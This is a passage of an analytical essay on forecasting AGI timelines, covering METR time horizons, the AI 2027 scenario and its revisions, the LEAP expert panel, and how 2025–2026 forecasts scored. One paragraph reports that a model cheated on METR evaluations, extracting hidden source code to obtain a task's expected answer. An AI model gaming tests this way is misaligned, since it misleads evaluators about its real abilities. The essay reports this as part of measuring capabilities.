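The first five rows are METR's January estimates. The row for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a quarter, so the January figures for the strongest models are probably a little high.

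Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in mid-January that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 hours. By early March the leading model had already reached 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative.

From o3 to the early Mythos Preview, the horizon grew about eightfold in a year, or one doubling every four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that every doubling in task length is an equal step in difficulty. It found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 may have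 come from models crossing this easy range. Because o3 had already crossed it, the growth since o3 is more informative than the growth before it.

### How much to trust a single horizon

The error ranges in the table are wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For the January set, METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026.

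In March, METR (2026) examined how much such choices affect the results. The estimated task lengths are noisy, with about 80% falling within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high on the whole, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the top models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

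Fitting the curve can also have odd effects. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve fairly flat. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public also lowered the horizon, to just over seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at the kind of optimization problem that several of them involve.

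By June, METR (2026) had detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

The growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon, because an error that affects every model equally raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. By contrast, a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder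 tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon is h today and doubles every d months, it reaches a target H after

d × log₂(H / h) months

Suppose the target is an AI that can complete tasks a work year long, or 2,000 hours, 80% of the time. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about 16 hours. In the original study, the 80% horizon was typically a fifth of the 50% horizon, which gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours in May 2026. The target is 625 times longer, or 9.3 doublings away. The horizon would reach it in mid-2029 if it doubled every four months, or in late 2031 if it doubled every seven.

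| Target at 80% success | Doublings | 3 months each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 5.7 | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 | Fall 2029 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Fall 2028 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | Early 2029 | End of 2029 | Fall 2032 |

The dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point or the target. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio held for Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon would be half of what the table assumes, and every date would be one doubling time later. Tripling the target adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. Increasing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the one-year target by more than two years.

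Kwa and colleagues chose a task length of one work month, at 50% success, as their target, partly because new employees often begin to justify their pay after about that long. In 2025 their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. From 16 hours in May 2026, the horizon would reach one work month around mid-2027 if it doubled every four months, and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven. These dates are one to two years earlier than the 2025 estimate because the horizon grew faster than the seven-month trend.

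Whether the faster rate will last depends on its cause. It began around the time developers started putting serious amounts of compute into reinforcement learning. If that explains it, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes such a large share of their compute that it can no longer grow faster than the total. Kwa and colleagues say that slower growth in compute could also slow the trend, and that AI's own contribution to AI research could speed it up.

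### The curve behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland and their coauthors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its programming early in 2027 and has AI far beyond human ability by about the end of that year. The supporting forecast covered the superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder but somewhat harder to reach.

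One of their two methods extended METR's trend. They took the current horizon, estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need, chose a doubling time and allowed for AI speeding up the research along the way. They gave each input a range of values, and a computer drew from those ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of dates. The other method started from a benchmark of research engineering and added time for each gap between the benchmark and real work.

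According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the timing of the story in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still his most likely single year. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. The title led many readers to think that the authors expected general AI in 2027.

The most likely year in a forecast usually comes before the median when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the forecast gives a 70% chance of arrival after 2027.

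In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published the best-known criticism. It was aimed mainly at the "superexponential" version of the trend, which had a large share of the forecast's weight. In that version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. The total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years.

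This makes the forecast strangely insensitive to what AI can do today. With the starting point and target used above, 9.3 doublings take 25 months instead of 37. If the best model were a thousand times worse, with an 80% horizon of 12 seconds, AI would reach the target 40 months later under steady doubling, but only ten months later on the superexponential curve. Titotal objected that the curve came with little justification, despite its strong effect on the answer, and that it fitted the historical data poorly.

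Lifland replied that the curve has to bend upward at some point, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Each doubling may also require fewer new skills as tasks get longer, since someone who can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one. He accepted some of the specific criticisms and corrected the model.

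The reply shows that the bend is plausible, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that each doubling should be 10% quicker than the last. Kwa and colleagues also accept that general AI could have an infinite horizon. But when METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, steady doubling fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a fixed date. The speedup since then could be the start of a bend or a one-time shift to a faster but steady rate.

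The first results fell below the scenario's curve. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the superexponential line stood at four hours by the end of that year. Opus 4.6's horizon was a little over one hour in February 2026. The scenario had been too fast by about two doublings, which take well under a year at the recent rate.

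### Later in December, earlier in April

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. The new model gave later dates, mostly because the project now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the programming. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

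Three months later they moved back. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median became mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030, and their medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) came forward by about a year and a half. They gave four main reasons:

- They switched to METR's January set of tasks, which shows a faster trend.
- They added three new models, which had kept to the fast trend since 2024.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
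- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The third reason largely follows from the first two, so one run of data accounts for most of the list. Its effect is large. Over 11 doublings, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves about 16 months. The lower requirement saves about six more, and it rests on one person's impression of one model. (The project's actual model is more complicated, so the savings don't add up exactly to the change in its dates.)

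The project also mentioned evidence from outside the benchmark, including that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. It also mentioned that some researchers at AI companies whom Kokotajlo and Lifland respect still predicted that AI research would be automated even sooner, though the two put little weight on this because many other researchers disagree.

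Press reports were still repeating the January dates in October 2026, by which time the project had revised them twice.

### Other yardsticks in the summer of 2026

The second revision moved the dates only slightly but changed the method. The AI Futures Project now saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on the time horizon. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and different assumptions about the superexponential curve can change the estimated date enormously. The project therefore added two more ways of estimating the date and gave most weight to the first.

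That method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

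The target is easier to justify than a horizon of one or three years, but the starting point is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey of Anthropic's employees, the average answer was 4. If the starting point is 1.2 instead of 2 and everything else stays the same, the date moves to spring 2029.

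The five-month doubling time has weaker support. The result of Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would imply a doubling every two months. The project adjusted this to about three and a half months because the second survey concerned an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

The third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue until it reaches the level the project would expect when the automated coder arrives. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the project expects growth to slow and assumes five- to sevenfold a year.

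All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods when they already had a rough view of the answer, and Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before settling his own estimates. The project admits that its members may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

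Kokotajlo also checked the forecast against the *AI 2027* story. By the project's count, events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, up from about 65% in April. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The count leaves out some misses, such as the story's prediction that China would merge its AI companies into a national effort by mid-2026.

Lifland set his own dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had done the same in 2025, when the model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder and he said 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. It gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. All of these forecasts assume that AI develops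 as fast as technically feasible, with no slowdown by governments, so a forecast of what will actually happen should be later.

### From tidy tasks to general work

Every date so far is for software tasks. METR's tasks are also unusually well defined. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to score the result. Most office work involves other people, changing circumstances and goals that no program can check.

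To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons in other fields, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. The horizons again grew roughly exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly between fields. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

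If AI improves at the same rate in all kinds of work, a field where its horizon is 100 times shorter lags by 6.6 doublings. That is a little over two years if each doubling takes four months, and almost four years if each takes seven. General AI would then arrive some years after the automated coder, even if the automated coder did not speed up other research.

The time horizons also depend on how well the people METR timed knew the work. They came to each task fresh, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave AI agents real jobs from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' success matched what the contractors' times predicted. An 80% horizon of 3.2 hours might then correspond to between 10 and 40 minutes of an experienced employee's time. This gap is one way to quantify Patel's complaint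 that AI doesn't learn on the job.

The assumption of equal growth rates is the weakest part of the argument. METR's original tasks all had to be gradable by a program, and developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on such tasks. The fast trend since 2024 could therefore hold only for work that a program can grade. The messiness test is only modest evidence against this, since even its messiest tasks had automatic scoring. When METR had people judge the agents' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially.

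Figures from AI companies also suggest a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons, estimated from models' scores on other benchmarks, with figures OpenAI and Google reported for their own research work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Horizons on the *AI 2027* curve were more than 110 times longer than either company's figure. Part of the gap may arise because the companies used the time their own staff take, and those staff know the work far better than METR's contractors knew theirs.

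A constant 33-fold gap equals five doublings, which would move the work-year target from mid-2029 to early 2031 if each doubling takes four months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR-based estimates did. Four months is a short period, and a company's mix of work can change within it. If the difference in growth persists, though, the lag will keep getting longer, and adding a fixed number of years to the date for software won't give the date for general AI.

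## What expert panels expected in 2025 and 2026, and how their forecasts scored

Extending METR's trend line uses one kind of evidence about one kind of work. Experts can consider more than that, but nobody can tell from a one-time survey whether their judgment is good. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 partly to address this. It sends the same people new questions every month, many about events only a year or two away, and scores the answers. The typical expert on the panel expects general AI in the 2050s. Specialists in AI safety gave dates in the early 2030s, and most leaders of AI companies gave earlier ones.

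### Who answers, and how

Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute wanted people a government would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and technical staff at the leading companies. It also questions 60 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

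Each survey has five or six questions, with past data and a rule for deciding the answer later. To forecast a quantity, such as a benchmark score, panelists give the values they think it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of staying below. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90, whereas AI Impacts' whole questionnaire took about 16 minutes. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy. Sarma and colleagues think that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

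Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. For staff of top AI labs, the shares were 18% and 8%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct both imbalances, and the results barely changed. But reweighting can't correct an imbalance nobody measured. For example, people who find the subject overblown may have been more likely to ignore the invitation.

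### From a conditional date to an overall one

The panel's median date of 2050 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April 20 to May 11, 2026, and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The overall probability for any date is the conditional one multiplied by that 80%:

P(T ≤ t) = P(T < 2100) × P(T ≤ t | T < 2100)

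The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the conditional median of 2050 and the conditional upper quartile of 2065 gives a date of about 2057. The same method moves the lower quartile from 2039 to about 2042. For superforecasters, the overall probability by 2047 is 40%.

These figures imply a hazard rate of about 1.7% a year until 2039 and 2.6% or 2.7% a year from then until 2065. The typical expert therefore doesn't treat the next few years as a special period in which present methods will either succeed or run out of money. This differs greatly from the view of Cotra and Kokotajlo, who both put much of their probability on early dates.

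The date depends partly on the panel's demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation. A footnote in the institute's announcement words it differently, requiring AI to outperform "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The best human is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but a "vast majority" of tasks can leave out some occupations. Such details could account for a few years of the gap between this panel and more optimistic groups.

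The same survey also shows how individual views changed, because the panel had answered one of its questions before. That question asks what level AI will reach by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Over the same period, 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Much of this movement may be noise, since almost as many participants made big moves down as up.

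### Doubt and disagreement in equal parts

To separate experts' own uncertainty from disagreement between them, which each supply about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts, Murphy and colleagues use the law of total variance. If T is the quantity being forecast and i is an expert picked at random, then

Var(T) = E[Var(T | i)] + Var(E[T | i])

Suppose one expert's forecast for general AI centers on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The experts' own uncertainty contributes ten squared, or 100, to the pooled variance. Their disagreement adds another 100, because each forecast centers ten years from their average of 2050. The pooled variance is therefore 200, and the pooled standard deviation is about 14 years. If both experts settled on 2050, the standard deviation would fall only to ten years. So even complete agreement among LEAP's experts would leave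 their forecasts more than two thirds as wide as they are now.

Murphy and colleagues estimated a variance from each person's three percentiles by fitting a smooth curve to them, which meant guessing how the half of the probability outside the quartiles was spread. The split between experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another also varies with the question. Experts' own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation in forecasts of the share of American working hours that AI would assist in 2025, and 53% in forecasts for 2030. Disagreement accounted for 59% of the variation in forecasts of the share of new drug sales in 2030 that would come from drugs discovered by AI.

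The written explanations suggest that some panelists disagree strongly. One expert saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another wrote that the rapid-progress scenario "is unhinged".

### Safety leaders and company leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of a private meeting on existential risk asked attendees in which year AGI would become 50% likely. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The median was 2033, the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and no one gave a year later than 2045. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Some of those jobs are physical, and one respondent wrote that the date would be one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

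The narrow range covers only these people's 50% dates, so it measures how much they disagree with each other, not how unsure each of them is. A commenter on the results mentioned Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence from that January, whose middle 80% ran from 2027 to 2195.

Company leaders mostly give a single date, and each is predicting a different event. Murphy and colleagues collected the 2025 statements in the table below. The two later statements come from The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind.

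| Who | When | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, median expert | Spring 2026 | Beats a 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation, and most of the panel agrees | About 2057 overall |
| Safety leaders, median | February 2026 | Could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2033 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | "Broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
| Altman | January 2025 | Roughly, does what very skilled people in important jobs can do | By January 2029 |
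| Hassabis | August 2025 | Has all the cognitive abilities people have | 2030 to 2035, possibly the early end |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The same | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI": does the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can do | 65% before 2028 |

Legg's threshold is the lowest, since it requires AI to do only what ordinary people can do. His forecast has also changed the least. He was already giving 2028 as his central date around 2011.

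The safety leaders' date is more than 20 years earlier than the LEAP panel's, even though their threshold includes some physical work and the panel's does not. Differences in definition therefore explain little of the gap.

Murphy and colleagues compared their panel with the company leaders more directly by asking the experts whether slow, moderate or rapid AI progress would most closely match reality in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. On average, experts gave this scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match, and the slow one 28%.

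The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that respondents had only those three options. An outcome slightly closer to "rapid" than to "moderate" would count as rapid even if AI had cured no diseases. The experts' probability that everything in the rapid scenario happens must therefore be lower than 23%.

### Selection, incentives and inside knowledge

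Selection is the easiest of these to see in the safety leaders' survey. The *AI 2027* critic titotal commented that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to go into AI safety. Another commenter complained that the organizers had partly chosen guests who shared their outlook and then given them memos arguing for it. The organizers accepted the point about selection, since the event was about existential risk, but thought the memos had little effect. The 2033 date is good evidence of what one well-informed community believes, but the near-agreement within that community adds little, because people who disagreed were less likely to attend.

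But the expectation that AGI will arrive soon has spread well beyond that community. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most participants expect AGI-like systems within a few years. Few of them can have direct evidence, so their views probably reflect whom they listen to.

Company leaders have an obvious incentive to say that general AI is close, because that belief helps them raise money, hire researchers and get the attention of governments. Other groups have weaker incentives. Academics risk looking foolish in two years if they predict AGI in 2028, but risk nothing by predicting 2060. LEAP's accuracy prizes counter these incentives well on questions about next year, but they can't do much on a question about 2050, since nobody will collect for decades.

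The leaders also know things that outsiders don't, because their companies use models for months before releasing them. A head start of months could justify a difference of 20 years or more only if the unreleased models settled something that outsiders still doubt, such as whether AI can take over AI research. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says their companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing it down. People who only wanted to promote a product would be unlikely to ask for that. However, the statement gives no date, and its signatories were self-selected.

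LEAP has less access to inside knowledge than its membership suggests. Staff of the top labs were less likely to take part, only 20 of the 76 industry members work at one of five leading companies, and several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between industry members and the economists, computer scientists and policy specialists, though the people who know most may not have answered.

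*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could favor that whether they expected AGI in five years or thirty, so the result doesn't show when they expect it to arrive.

### How to score a forecast

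LEAP scores forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 20% scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r, the expected score is

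p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when r equals p, so forecasters can't expect a better score by overstating or understating their probabilities. For quantities, LEAP uses a rule with the same property. It penalizes a 25th-percentile forecast three times as heavily for being too high as for being too low by the same amount.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 20% chance do happen. Many misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, and forecasters have often underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, domain experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks. Superforecasters did worse despite their skill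 at forecasting elections and wars, giving 9%, 7% and 20%.

### The forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI's progress by the end of the year, and 421 people did. Most were early in their careers and expected general AI soon, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column shows how often the result fell within the 80% ranges that some forecasters gave.

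| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert level = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
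| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasts were respectably accurate. The medians were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Overall, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the result, close to the 80% that should. The worst error was on revenue, where Epoch AI found that many forecasters had assumed growth of two to three times a year, when the real figure was nearly five. They also expected the public to worry more than it did.

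These forecasters responded quickly to new evidence but slightly overreacted. OpenAI announced o3's results while the survey was open, including a jump on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast went from around 30% below the final result before the announcement to around 10% above it afterward.

### A year that outran the panel

LEAP's panelists did much worse on the same mathematics benchmark. In the summer of 2025, its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The score was 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who sits on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected.

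The two groups differed partly because they started from different figures. AI Digest's readers saw OpenAI's own figure of about 25%, while LEAP showed its panel 19%. But the panel also had six more months of evidence.

In the spring of 2026, METR's time horizon, the length of the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success, was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a measurement already close to that, 3.1 hours, on May 8, three days before the survey closed. The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for eight hours. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, so their forecast implied that each doubling would take about two years. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours by the fall of 2027. Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question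 and gave 2028.

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the faster progress continued. He also assumed benchmark scores would rise by a steady number of points. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one after a few doublings.

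His survey of the field isn't neutral. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and the finding that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred suits that argument. He does include his own wrong forecasts, though, and the figures he uses are public.

### Mathematics

The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. Todd reports that the more than 1,000 researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem.

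AI did it in 21 months. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, the company released hundreds more results. One of them, which Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), proves the Unique Games Conjecture and so settles how well computers can approximate the answers to many hard problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Armstrong and Sotala had used that hypothesis in 2012 as their example of a problem where nobody could predict when the necessary insight would come.

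djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 277 experts for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) in August and September 2025, a year before the Navier–Stokes proof. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. A quarter gave 10% or less, for a Brier score of 0.81 or worse, and a quarter gave 50% or more, for a score of 0.25 or better. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 for a harder version, in which the AI works independently and a journal publishes the proof.

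The difference between those questions matters because credit for the Navier–Stokes result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. LEAP's wording covers the result whoever is right, but the phrase "operating independently" may not.

Almost nobody had publicly predicted any of this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as someone who did, in July 2025, and notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". Todd himself wrongly expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Much of the case against present methods depends on such a gap.

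The miss has less obvious implications for general AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers had put solving a Millennium Prize Problem 27 years away and HLMI, which includes every task, only 24. They were wrong about which abilities would come late, and mathematics turned out to suit AI because a program can check a proof. People who gave late dates for general AI because they expected slow progress everywhere should now give much earlier ones. Those who expected AI to do very well on checkable problems and poorly at office work have less reason to change their dates. The panel gave its 2050 date in May, before most of these results.

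### On time, or too early

Forecasters did better on the economy. Like most of them, Todd expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. The typical panelist thought AI would assist 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. It is too early to score the median expert's forecast that American white-collar jobs would grow 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% on the recent trend. It is also too early to score Amodei's May 2025 warning that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years.

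Revenue is an exception, and it counts against the view that AI does well on tests without being useful. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* was too low. It forecast $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year may turn out too high.

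The forecasts that expected progress too soon came mostly from company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks high-profile predictions, had graded five by September and counted four as misses (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code that year, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce.

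Todd judges the leaders more kindly, as only a little too optimistic. He thinks anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The two verdicts are compatible, because under pass-or-fail grading a forecast that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never comes true. For deciding how soon to prepare, an error of a year is much better than an error of a decade. But Todd's rule of thumb comes from forecasts about the next year or so, and nobody knows how much extra time to add to a forecast of general AI.

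### Does a good record favor an early date?

If people who expect general AI early also forecast the near future better, that would be a reason to trust their dates. To test this, Epoch AI compared AI Digest's forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the early group averaged −0.014 and the later group averaged 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 39% of the time.

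The test is weak because it covers only one year and five benchmarks that tend to rise together. Also, nine in ten of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2040, so the "later" group was mostly people who expected it in the 2030s, and the result can't be used to judge between forecasts of 2030 and 2060.

Murphy and colleagues examined the same issue among members of the public who had taken part in earlier studies. Past accuracy correlated only weakly with forecasts of AI progress, never more strongly than 0.27 in either direction, so more accurate people did not systematically expect either more progress or less.

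At the group level, however, AI Digest's readers, who gave early dates, were close on FrontierMath, while LEAP's experts, who gave late ones, were years off. But LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, while the readers had signed up for a newsletter about AI trends. The readers may have forecast benchmarks better because they followed them.

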